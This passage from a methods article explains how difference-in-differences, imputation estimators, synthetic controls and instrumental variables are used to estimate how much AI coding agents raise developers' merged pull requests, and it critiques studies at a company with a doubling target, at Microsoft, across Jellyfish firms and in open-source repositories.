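Suppose developers merge 12 pull requests a month before adopting an agent and 18 after. Over the same period, colleagues without the agent go from 8 to 10.

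| Merged pull requests a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 12 | 18 | +6 |
| Colleagues without the agent | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Difference | 4 | 8 | +4 |

A before-after comparison would credit the agent with 6 pull requests, and a comparison of the two groups afterwards would credit it with 8. Difference-in-differences subtracts the colleagues' change from the adopters' change:

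(18 − 12) − (10 − 8) = 4

The colleagues' increase of 2 is an estimate of the increase the adopters would have had without the agent, so the counterfactual is 14 pull requests a month.

### Parallel trends

The answer of 4 is correct only if the two groups would have changed alike without the agent. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. If Y(0) is a developer's output without the agent, it requires that

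average change in Y(0) among adopters = average change in Y(0) among colleagues

The comparison still works if adopters are more productive than their colleagues from the start, because a constant gap of 4 pull requests cancels out. But it overstates the agent's effect if adopters would have improved faster than their colleagues anyway. If they would have reached 16 pull requests without the agent, its true effect is 2.

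The parallel-trends assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in pull requests or in percentages. The colleagues' output grew by 2 pull requests, or 25%. If the adopters would have gained 2 pull requests without the agent, the counterfactual is 14 and the agent raised output by 29%. If they would have gained 25%, the counterfactual is 15 and the agent raised output by 20%. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* warns that trends that are parallel in numbers will generally not be parallel in logarithms, and that researchers often have no obvious reason to prefer one scale.

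The comparison also assumes that the agent has no effect before it arrives and no effect on the colleagues in the comparison group. The first assumption fails if developers put off tedious work in February because they expect an agent in March.

Researchers usually check parallel trends by comparing the groups in the months before adoption. Similar trends are reassuring, but they prove little about what would have happened later. The same review gives the example of boys and girls, whose average heights rise together until about age 13 and then diverge. A study relying on this check could wrongly attribute the divergence to bar mitzvahs. The check can also miss a real difference in trends when the data are noisy. In a simple case with one period on each side of adoption, a steady drift between the groups that the check would detect only half the time would also produce a false effect half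 the time.

### Early adopters as controls

In most companies, developers adopt an agent at different times. This staggered adoption provides more comparisons, but some of them are misleading if the benefit grows with use. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) illustrates this problem using two units and three periods. The numbers below adapt that example to two developers who would each merge 10 pull requests a month without an agent. The agent adds 2 pull requests in the first month of use and 6 in the second.

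| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, who adopts in February | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Developer B, who adopts in March | 10 | 10 | 12 |

From January to February, A gains 2 pull requests and B gains none, so the comparison gives the correct effect of 2. From February to March, B adopts and gains 2, but A gains 4 because the agent has become more useful to A. With A as the control, adoption appears to have reduced B's output by 2 pull requests.

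The standard regression, which gives every developer and every month its own baseline, averages the two comparisons and estimates an effect of zero. But the agent added an average of 3.3 pull requests in the three months of use. If A had reached 18 in March, the estimate would have been a loss of 1 pull request.

Borusyak and colleagues call the comparison with an earlier adopter a "forbidden" one. Their remedy, the imputation estimator, has three steps:

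1. Estimate each developer's usual level and each month's shared change using only the months in which developers had not yet adopted.
2. Use these estimates to predict what each adopter would have produced without the agent.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual output, and average the differences.

The method requires at least one developer who has not adopted the agent. In the example, everyone has the agent in March, so the data cannot show what March would have been like without it. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) makes the same point about rollouts that eventually reach everyone. Adding a third developer who never adopts the agent and always merges 10 would solve the problem. The imputation estimator would then give the correct average of 3.3, while the standard regression would give 2 because it would put no weight on A's large gain in March.

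Another remedy, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, calculates a separate effect for each group of developers who adopted in the same month. It measures each change from the last month before adoption, whereas the imputation estimator uses the average of all earlier months. A longer baseline reduces noise, but it also gives the groups' trends more time to diverge.

These corrections seldom reverse a conclusion. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) compared the methods on 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. The standard estimate had the opposite sign to the imputation estimate in 12.0% of comparisons and to a Callaway and Sant'Anna-type estimate in 14.9%, though many of those reversals could have been noise. The newer methods also had larger standard errors, by 9% and 40% on average, respectively.

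### A company told to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used all three methods on data from one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company paid for two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not limit how much anyone used them.

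The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months, from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used the tools' usage logs to determine when each developer adopted one. Their estimates use the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the logs, 451 of these developers adopted a tool and 113 never did.

Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold, so new staff do not explain the increase. Estimates of how much of it came from AI depend heavily on the comparison used. He and colleagues report most of their estimates in log points, where a coefficient b means that output was multiplied by eᵇ.

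| Estimate | Log points | Output multiplied by | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw before-after | 0.74 | 2.09 | April 2026 with January to April 2025 |
| Change at the mandate date | 0.093 | 1.10 | Months after June 2025 with earlier months, with AI use held constant |
| Pooled adoption effect | 0.354 | 1.42 | A developer's months with AI use with the same developer's other months |
| With calendar-month controls | 0.201 | 1.22 | As above, relative to all colleagues in the same month |
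| Imputation estimator | 0.132 | 1.14 | Colleagues who had not yet adopted, with all earlier months as the baseline |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.162 | 1.18 | Colleagues who had not yet adopted, with the last month before adoption as the baseline |
| Preferred estimate | 0.38 | 1.46 | Predicted gain at the level of AI use in April 2026, with calendar-month controls |

The raw figure includes the effects of everything that changed at the company in a year. The change at the mandate date is a small increase after June 2025 that adopters and non-adopters shared, and it may be due to something else that began at about the same time.

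The pooled estimate allows for only that one shared step. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, when most developers were already using AI, so the regression attributes much of the rise to adoption whether or not AI caused it. Adding calendar-month controls, which remove any change that everyone shared in a given month, lowers the estimate from 0.354 to 0.201.

### Why the stricter estimates are lower

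Even with calendar-month controls, the regression still compares later adopters with earlier ones. If the benefit grows over time, these comparisons should make the estimate too low, as they did for developers A and B, and removing them should raise it. But the estimate fell to 0.132 with the imputation estimator and 0.162 with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, both of which leave these comparisons out.

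He and colleagues attribute the fall to the sharp increase in output in early 2026, which also occurred among developers who had not yet adopted the tool. The stricter methods treat that increase as unrelated to AI and subtract it. But a comparison group is meant to remove changes that also happen to people without the tool, so the explanation works only if AI also raised the output of the developers counted as non-adopters.

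The usage logs may have missed some AI use. Of the 113 developers who never appeared in them, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI. Another 87 developers had such a pull request before their first recorded use. When He and colleagues counted either a logged use or a labelled pull request as adoption, the pooled estimate rose from 0.354 to 0.410. They did not report the stricter estimates with this correction, which would have been the more useful test.

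How the main regression treats idle months may also contribute. If a developer who has adopted AI records no use of it in a month, the regression counts them as a non-user for that month. A developer on leave for most of a month would then produce little and count as working without AI, which exaggerates the benefit. The stricter methods normally treat adoption as permanent, so they would avoid this error.

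Chance could also explain the gap. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate is larger than the imputation estimate, but it is not significant even at the 10% level because the method is less precise on these data. Its 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.03 or lower to 0.35 or higher, which includes both zero and the 0.201 from the regression with calendar-month controls.

### The preferred figure of 1.46

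He and colleagues prefer an estimate that lets the benefit increase with use. It adds two terms, with calendar-month controls throughout:

gain = 0.11 for using AI + 0.025 × log(1 + lines of AI-written code accumulated so far)

At the usage level of April 2026, the total gain is 0.38 log points, or 1.46 times the output. The jump at adoption accounts for 0.11 log points (about 12% more pull requests), and accumulated use accounts for the rest, roughly 70% of the gain.

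That part of the estimate is less secure because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may cause high use. He and colleagues used the total up to the previous month to reduce this problem, but they still call the result an association and rely on its direction more than its size.

The logarithm also makes the gain come early. The first 1,000 lines add 0.17 log points, and each later doubling adds less than 0.02. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that developers slowly learn to use the tools better.

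A month-by-month analysis seems to show slower growth, with output at 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. The nine-month figure may partly reflect a company-wide rise in output in spring 2026, when many developers who had started using Claude Code soon after the mandate reached their ninth month. The analysis controls for the mandate but not for each calendar month.

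The estimates with calendar-month controls put the gain between 14% and 46%. They are not directly comparable, because the highest describes heavy use at the end of the period, while the lower ones average over all the months since adoption. None of them supports the idea that AI alone doubled output. Dividing the raw ratio of 2.09 by 1.46 leaves a factor of about 1.4 for everything else, including any effect of AI that the comparison group shared.

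### A model release that never happened

Better models are an obvious possible explanation for the rest, as they were for Chiron. Anthropic released three models during the study, and He and colleagues tested whether output jumped after each release. They estimated that output fell 12% after Sonnet 4.5, fell a further 19% after Opus 4.5 and then rose 85% after Opus 4.6.

These results are implausible, and a placebo test confirmed that something was wrong. The researchers ran the same kind of regression as if a model had come out in August 2025, a month with no release. They should have found no effect, but they found a highly significant fall of 21%, larger than the falls after two of the real releases.

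The regression compares all the months after a date with all the months before it, so it picks up anything that changed over the year. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and all the releases came during that period. He et al. concluded that they could not separate the effect of better models from that of greater use.

The placebo result discredits the estimates for the releases but not those for adoption, because the regression compares developers within the same month, which removes any change that affects everybody in August. But better models are probably part of what adopters gained, so the adoption estimates describe the effect of the tools available at the time, not of a fixed product.

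### Did developers game the target?

He and colleagues made several checks for gaming of the target, such as splitting one change into several pull requests.

Pressure from the target affected everyone from June 2025, but output changed little then and rose when individual developers began using AI, so the timing does not suggest that the pressure caused the rise.

Pull requests also became larger. The median grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. But because AI tends to write longer code, developers could have split their work and still submitted larger pull requests. Also, with calendar-month controls, the number of lines changed per developer rose by only 0.06 log points at adoption, which was not significant, while the number of pull requests rose by 0.14.

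The extra work was not mainly routine. At the April 2026 level of use, AI multiplied the number of new-feature pull requests by an estimated 2.1, bug fixes by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. The researchers classified the work from titles and branch names, which AI may write differently from people. They also had no access to the company's list of issues, so they could not rule out that some fixes repaired defects AI had introduced. However, developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a fix in the two weeks after merging their own AI-labelled pull request, and the share of changes later reversed did not rise.

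More time working explains some of the gain. Developers worked on 15.2 days a month after adoption instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues calculate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

The checks make crude gaming unlikely, but they do not measure whether customers received more useful software. He and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the value of the added code. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

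### Twice as many reviews for each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
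| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the change. But the number of pull requests had grown so much that the typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment.

AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The labelled pull requests were not chosen at random and may have contained harder changes. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so the company could meet it even if people reviewed a smaller share of the code.

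Merge rates and reversals stayed roughly constant, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But neither measure captures security flaws or code that will be hard to change in two years.

### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers a much larger company, Microsoft, and uses a different comparison. In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run from a text terminal. The researchers tracked merged pull requests until 29 April, shortly before Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose access to Claude Code.

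Its main estimate uses a synthetic control, a prediction of the adopters' output based on the output of people who did not adopt. *Non-parametric identifiability and sensitivity analysis of synthetic control models* (2023) illustrates the idea with an advertising campaign in one region. An analyst finds a weighted combination of sales in other regions that closely matched sales in that region before the campaign. The same combination then predicts what the region's later sales would have been without the campaign.

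At Microsoft, the calculation went as follows:

1. The researchers selected engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week window before the rollout.
2. They took a sample of similarly active engineers who never used either agent, divided them randomly into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day.
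3. They fitted a model to the 461 days before the rollout to learn how the ten series predicted the adopters' output.
4. They used the model to predict the adopters' output without the agents over the following 115 days, and compared this with what the adopters actually merged.

CausalImpact, the software for the last two steps, implements the method in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (2015). As *Causal Inference for Time series Analysis* (2021) explains, the method produces a probability distribution for the counterfactual series, so subtracting the prediction from the actual output gives a range of plausible effects.

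Adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. The intervals for the two periods overlap widely, so the apparent decline may be noise.

A synthetic control is more flexible than simple difference-in-differences because it does not require both groups to change by the same amount. If adopters' output had always fallen 20% further than their colleagues' over Christmas, the model could account for that. It does assume that the relationship between the groups would have stayed the same without the rollout.

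Microsoft's researchers limited this advantage by forming the ten groups at random from the same population. Such groups differ mainly by chance, so no weighted average of them can resemble the adopters much more closely than the overall average does. Groups based on product or type of work would have had real differences that the model could use in weighting them.

### October instead of January

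Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested the model by pretending that the rollout had taken place on 6 October 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so the model did not produce a large gain where no rollout had occurred.

The interval is too wide to rule out a moderate drift. If adopters had already been gaining 8.6% on their colleagues, and that gap had then stayed constant, the estimate of 24.0% would fall to about 14%, which would still be substantial.

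A placebo date in October also cannot detect a difference that began in January. The researchers chose adopters who were active in the first full working week of the year and compared them with people who never used the agents during the period. Engineers who went on long leave or moved to another job in January would be more likely to be in the comparison group. If they stayed in the data, they would lower the comparison group's average and make the agents look better. Everyone in both groups was active before the rollout, so this problem would not have shown up in October.

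The 24% estimate measures what command-line agents added for engineers who could already use other AI tools, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. Microsoft's engineers had used other forms of GitHub Copilot for several years, including code completion, chat and an agent inside the code editor, and the comparison group could still use them.

### The same engineer in different weeks

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without the agents. Their regression controls for lasting differences between engineers and for anything that affected the whole company in a given week. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days.

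This design does not compare adopters with non-adopters, so differences in talent or motivation between those groups cannot affect it. But it is more easily biased by changes in how much an engineer works from week to week. Suppose an engineer merges one pull request every working day and uses an agent every day without benefiting from it. A full week has five days of use and five pull requests, while a week with two days of leave has three of each. The full week has 67% more pull requests only because the engineer worked two more days.

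The type of work can also affect both measures, since a week of coding involves more agent use and more pull requests than a week of planning meetings. Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that heavier use may coincide with easier tasks, and they describe the result as an association. They reply that *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, an earlier Microsoft study with a similar design, controlled for effort and still found gains. This makes it less likely that working time explains the whole pattern, but the earlier study covered a different tool, so it cannot show how much of the 50.1% would remain after controlling for effort.

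The comparison between the two agents has the same weakness. Among engineers who used only one agent, weeks with Copilot CLI had 24.9% more merged pull requests than weeks without it, while weeks with Claude Code had 11.4% more. Engineers may use the agents for different tasks, and Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's systems better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and disclose that this may have influenced their questions and interpretation.

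### People choose when to adopt

Adopters differed from their colleagues at both companies. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters' output before adoption was almost two standard deviations above that of other developers. At Microsoft, engineers who created at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who created none.

Difference-in-differences cancels out stable gaps between adopters and their colleagues. A change that begins at the same time as adoption is a more serious problem. For example, a developer might move to a new product, find that an agent suits the new code, and start merging more pull requests because new products need many small changes. The months before adoption would look normal, and the jump would appear when the developer started using the agent.

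He and colleagues reply that output was flat before adoption and that all developers faced the same target, whether or not they used AI. They also argue that a one-off change in working habits would raise output once, whereas the gain kept growing for months. The flat output rules out a long upward drift before adoption. The continued growth is less persuasive evidence, because much of the later growth coincided with the company-wide rise in early 2026. The within-person comparison at Microsoft avoids bias from which people use the agent, but not from when they choose to use it.

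Adoption also spreads through teams. An engineer at Microsoft had more than three times the odds of trying Copilot CLI if over a quarter of the people who shared their manager's manager had recently used it. A product launch or a change of manager could therefore affect many adopters at once. The standard errors in He and colleagues' study and in Microsoft's within-person analysis account for repeated measurements of the same developer but not for shocks shared by a whole team, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

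A company could avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing who gets access first. Athey and Imbens (2018) show in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that the standard estimate is then an unbiased measure of a weighted average effect.

### Colleagues share the same reviewers

Both studies also rely on the adopters not affecting the comparison group's output, which is doubtful when the two groups review each other's code. In the example at the start of this section, colleagues went from 8 pull requests a month to 10. Suppose the adopters' extra code fills the review queue and colleagues reach only 9. The estimated effect rises from 4 to (18 − 12) − (9 − 8) = 5, so the agent appears more effective because it has slowed colleagues down. If the groups are the same size, the company has gained 4 pull requests per adopter and lost 1 per colleague,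 a net gain of 3 per adopter.

The estimate can also be too low, because AI can raise the comparison group's output. Engineers at Microsoft described using the agents to write documentation and build tools for their teams, which could help colleagues who never opened an agent. At the company with the doubling target, automated review and approval may have let non-adopters merge their work sooner.

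He and colleagues count the changes in review as part of the effect of adoption, so they deliberately do not control for them. That is reasonable for the adopters, since a company that introduces agents will probably have to change its review process too. But it does not correct the comparison, because the non-adopters also worked under the changed process. The two groups' pull requests alone do not show the direction of the error, because a longer queue and faster approval may both have affected the same people.

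## Comparisons across many firms and repositories

Comparing whole firms avoids most of the interference between adopters and their colleagues, because firms seldom share code reviewers. If an agent's users slow down everyone else in the firm, the firm's result includes the slowdown. Many firms also keep records of finished work, which a count of pull requests leaves out.

### More pull requests, but few extra finished projects

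Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, issue updates and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They used difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that did so later or not at all, and estimated separate effects for agents and for the simpler assistants that preceded them.

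| Change after a firm adopts | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |
| Resolved issues and completed projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

An issue counts as resolved once its code is running in production. The estimates for agents rule out a rise in finished output of more than 12% over its earlier average.

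Firms may still have benefited, since a 5% or 10% increase in finished work would fall within that limit. But if they finished at most 12% more work while submitting 23% more pull requests, each finished piece of work required, on average, at least 10% more pull requests than before (1.23 / 1.12 = 1.10).

Output could also have grown while the number of resolved issues stayed flat, if the issues had become larger. Suppose a firm resolves 100 issues a month that would each take an engineer two days, and later resolves 100 a month that would each take two and a half. Its output has risen by 25%. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed.

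This makes larger issues an unlikely explanation, though the test could miss some increases in scope. For an earlier article, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton trained a model on the text of issues to sort them by type of work. If the predictions of length also depend on the text, they would miss cases where the wording stayed the same but engineers delivered a more thorough solution.

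### The queue for review

After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that code review had become a bottleneck.

Suppose a team submits 10 pull requests a day and a fifth of them need a second review after revision, which makes 12 reviews a day. The reviewers can do 13.2, so they keep up. Agents then raise submissions by 23%, to 12.3 a day, which would require 14.8 reviews. The team can now merge only 11 pull requests a day (13.2 / 1.2), 10% more than before, and the queue grows by 1.3 pull requests a day.

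The loss is greater if agents also lower the quality of the pull requests. If three in ten need a second review, the limit falls to 10.15 a day (13.2 / 1.3). The team then merges 1.5% more pull requests, although it submits 23% more.

A firm can relieve the review bottleneck by adding reviewers or automating reviews. The company that He and colleagues studied relied mainly on automation, and its engineers merged many more pull requests. Review may not be the only constraint. Jellyfish suggests that work can also get stuck in requirements, design or testing, and that cautious firms may use AI mostly for maintenance. The longer reviews are direct evidence of a bottleneck in review, but they don't show how much finished output would rise if reviewers had unlimited time.

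### Firms as adopters

Chen and Stratton's estimates for code output are at the lower end of those in recent research, probably because they date adoption by firm. In their earlier article, they treated a firm as adopting AI on the day it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor. From then on, they counted every engineer as an adopter, including those who never opened the tool. If 40 of a firm's 100 engineers use an agent and each of them produces 50% more, the firm's output rises by only 20%.

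The firm-level figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to buy a tool, because some of its engineers will ignore the tool too. It resembles the intention-to-treat effect in an experiment, except that the firms chose when to adopt.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows individual users instead, combining records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with data on their use of AI. The cumulative effect was a 40% increase in commits with code completion, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents. The corresponding increases were smaller for projects (50%) and releases (30%). According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, releases in popular app stores also increased, without a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews.

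The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A 30% gain in releases among users would average out to 12% across a firm where 40% of engineers used the tools. The 30% also includes the effect of code completion, which many firms already had when they adopted agents. In both studies, AI raised the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software.

### Agents in open-source repositories

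Researchers can study open-source projects without access to company records, which are usually private. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, whose estimates of lines and commits appeared earlier, uses *AIDev* (2026), a public dataset of pull requests that agents submitted on GitHub. The researchers searched each repository's history from January 2024 to November 2025 for signs of an agent, such as a branch name beginning with "claude/" or an agent's account as the author. They defined a repository's adoption date as the first month with a pull request that showed one of these signs.

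They then divided the adopters by whether the repository had already contained configuration files for an AI code editor, such as Cursor. Comparison repositories had to match on this too. The matching worked as follows:

1. A statistical model estimated how likely each repository was to adopt an agent in a given month, based on its age, its activity in the previous six months and its longer history.
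2. Each adopter received up to three comparison repositories with a similar estimated probability and the same main programming language.
3. The researchers used the imputation estimator to compare the two groups.

| | No earlier AI tool visible | Earlier AI tool visible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison repositories | 606 | 73 |
| Average change in commits (95% interval) | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
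| Average change in lines added (95% interval) | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |

In repositories without a visible earlier tool, commits rose by 111% and lines added by 216% in the month of adoption. The gain in lines stayed between about 49% and 109% for the next six months. Repositories with an earlier tool had 16% to 28% more commits for about three months. The estimates then fell to zero and later became negative.

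The second group may already have gained speed from AI editors, in which case the estimate measures only what agents added. These repositories were also busier and more popular, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122. Maintainers of a busy project may have less time to review an agent's contributions, which would limit the gain even if they had never used AI before. The study cannot separate these explanations because prior AI use and project size were correlated.

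The result for the second group is also imprecise. Its interval for commits includes a 23% gain, so agents may have helped these projects moderately. The evidence for the apparent decline by the sixth month is even weaker, because only repositories that adopted agents by May 2025 had six later months of data.

Match quality is another concern. Given one adopter and one non-adopter, the model assigned the adopter the higher probability of adopting between 92% and 99% of the time, which means that few non-adopters closely resembled the adopters.

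An earlier study with a similar design, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), examined projects that adopted Cursor. Its comparison group probably included projects that already used older AI tools, so it too measured an additional gain. The extra speed was large at first but faded within months. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lasting changes were 30% more warnings from code-checking software and a 41% rise in cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Agents raised complexity by similar amounts, 35% in projects without an earlier AI tool and 43% in those with one.

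Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reanalysed the agent data by whether a repository contained written instructions for AI tools. Commits rose by 28% to 38% with or without instructions. Among projects with no earlier AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without instructions and 27% with them. More disciplined teams may be more likely to write instructions, so the instructions may not have caused the difference in complexity. The commit gains come from the same repositories as the original analysis, so they do not independently confirm its findings.

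### Reviewers became more lenient without agents too

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) shows how a before-after comparison can lead people to attribute to agents a change that happened everywhere. The study followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after the repositories adopted agents. After adoption, reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. From these data alone, one could reasonably have concluded that agents make reviewers careless.

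But Awan also followed 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in the same way, so subtracting one change from the other removed the apparent effect. Pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, a change the comparison group did not match, and testing improved slightly. The longer descriptions may not reflect more care, since AI can write them.

The comparison does not rule out that AI contributed to the change in reviewing. Developers in the control repositories may have used AI privately to check code, or picked up new habits in other projects that had agents.

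Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from the same public dataset. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and reviewers left fewer comments on the code. Yu and colleagues think these changes fit reviewers who approve out of habit better than reviewers who have learned to trust good code, though they cannot rule out that the agents improved.

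The study had no repositories without agents for comparison, so it used human pull requests in the same repositories. Their approval rate fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. This is evidence against reviewers having become more lenient in general, but agents may have affected the human pull requests too. If developers gave agents more of the easy work, the approval rate would rise for agents' code and fall for people's, because people would be left with harder changes. The median size of agents' pull requests did not fall, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty.

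### Adoption dates that depend on output

Public data rarely show when a developer installed an agent, so researchers usually date adoption from the first commit or pull request that bears the agent's name. This is a problem when commits or pull requests are also the outcome, because adoption can then be recorded only in months with some output, and the recorded dates tend to fall in busy months.

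Suppose a developer makes 20 commits in a busy month and none in a quiet one, and half of all months are busy, so the average is 10 a month. The first commit with an agent has to fall in a busy month, so output appears to double from 10 to 20 at adoption, even if the agent has no effect. Comparing the adopter with other developers does not remove this error, because they can be busy or quiet that month and so average 10. Afterwards the adopter's average returns to 10.

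This produces a jump that soon disappears. The same pattern would appear if people tried a tool eagerly and then lost interest. The 111% jump in the first month of the repository study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of agents. The later months are better evidence, particularly where the gain lasted for half a year.

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) tried to deal with this problem directly. They followed 5,346 developers over 28 months to study whether Claude Code led them to work in more programming languages, not whether it made them faster. They dated adoption from each developer's first commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and compared adopters with developers who adopted later but had not yet done so.

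In the month of adoption, developers used 2.5 more languages than expected, compared with an average of 0.9 before. The difference fell to 1.2 a month later and to 0.7 the month after that. Since the first Claude commit could itself have added a language, Quispe and Xu repeated the analysis in several ways:

- They removed the language that each developer's first Claude commit had introduced, and the effect remained significant.
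- They removed every commit that listed Claude as a co-author, and about two-thirds of the effect remained.
- They allowed for effects one month before the recorded date, because developers may try an agent before they publish anything written with it.

The second check shows that the increase does not come only from counting Claude's own commits. It does not eliminate the problem of busy months, because a busy developer also makes more commits without Claude. Busy spells can last several months, which would keep the apparent effect above zero throughout. Some of the remaining commits may also contain unlabelled code from Claude.

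Quispe and Xu found that developers who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience. A general burst of activity would not easily explain that difference. But a Python programmer may install Claude Code because they have already decided to build something in Rust, and that decision would then explain both the installation and the new language. Quispe and Xu consider this the main threat to their results and call their estimates associations.

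### AI use that leaves no trace

Researchers can also mistake AI users for non-adopters. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and Matricon, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one. Agents often sign their commits, but code completion usually leaves no trace, and developers can paste code from a chat window without mentioning it.

Unrecorded agent users in the comparison group make a useful tool look less effective. Suppose an agent raises output by 30%, and 40% of the comparison group start using one at the same time as the adopters. Output rises by 30% among adopters and by an average of 12% in the comparison group, so the study finds a gain of only 16% (1.30 / 1.12). If the unrecorded users had started long before the study, they would not distort the comparison in this way, because their output would already include the agent's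 effect when the study began.

Quispe and Xu searched for signatures of seven competing tools and excluded 214 developers who had used one before adopting Claude Code. They describe this number as a lower bound on such use. The division of repositories by earlier AI use has the same problem, because developers on a project labelled "no earlier AI tool visible" may still use an AI editor every day without adding configuration files to the repository.

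### Which repositories researchers include

*AIDev* contains 932,791 pull requests by agents, but only 33,596 (3.6%) are in its selection of repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark and a rough measure of popularity). Researchers often exclude unpopular repositories because many are exercises or abandoned experiments. The popular projects that remain tend to have more users and stricter reviewers, so results from them may not apply to private company code or to the small projects where most agents' pull requests are made.

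Requiring a minimum amount of AI use can cause a more serious bias. The repository study included adopters only if they had at least ten pull requests by agents, while Quispe and Xu required at least five commits with Claude. These rules exclude people who try an agent once, but they also exclude many for whom it did not work. If half of adopters gain 40% and continue, while the other half gain nothing and stop, the average gain is 20%, but a study of only those who continued would report 40%. Quispe and Xu state that their results apply to sustained adopters.

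Restricting a study to public repositories can also distort measured output, because a developer who moves a private project to a public repository will appear to produce more without doing any additional work.

### Contract reviews scheduled before Copilot existed

Firm-level studies avoid some of these errors because licence records show when a firm adopted a tool. But firms still choose when to adopt. Chen and Stratton argue that legal approval, security checks and pilots take longer in some firms than in others for reasons unrelated to growth. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, use part of this variation without relying on the dates firms chose.

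Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub's platform for large organisations. These firms have scheduled contract reviews, where their legal, security and purchasing staff meet GitHub's sales representatives. Adding a new product at a review is easier than organising a separate purchase. GitHub launched Copilot for these customers in January 2023, and the study used the review dates on record in December 2022. A firm with a review in February therefore had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in October, for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

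Twelve months after a review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than they would have been without one. Raymond and Dillon used this difference to calculate the effect of adoption:

effect of adoption = effect of the review on the outcome / effect of the review on adoption

For example, if 100 firms are the same size, and reviews affect their output only by causing 20 of them to adopt a tool, then any gain from the reviews comes from those 20. If the reviews raise average output across all 100 firms by 2%, output at the 20 adopters rose by 10% on average (0.02 / 0.20).

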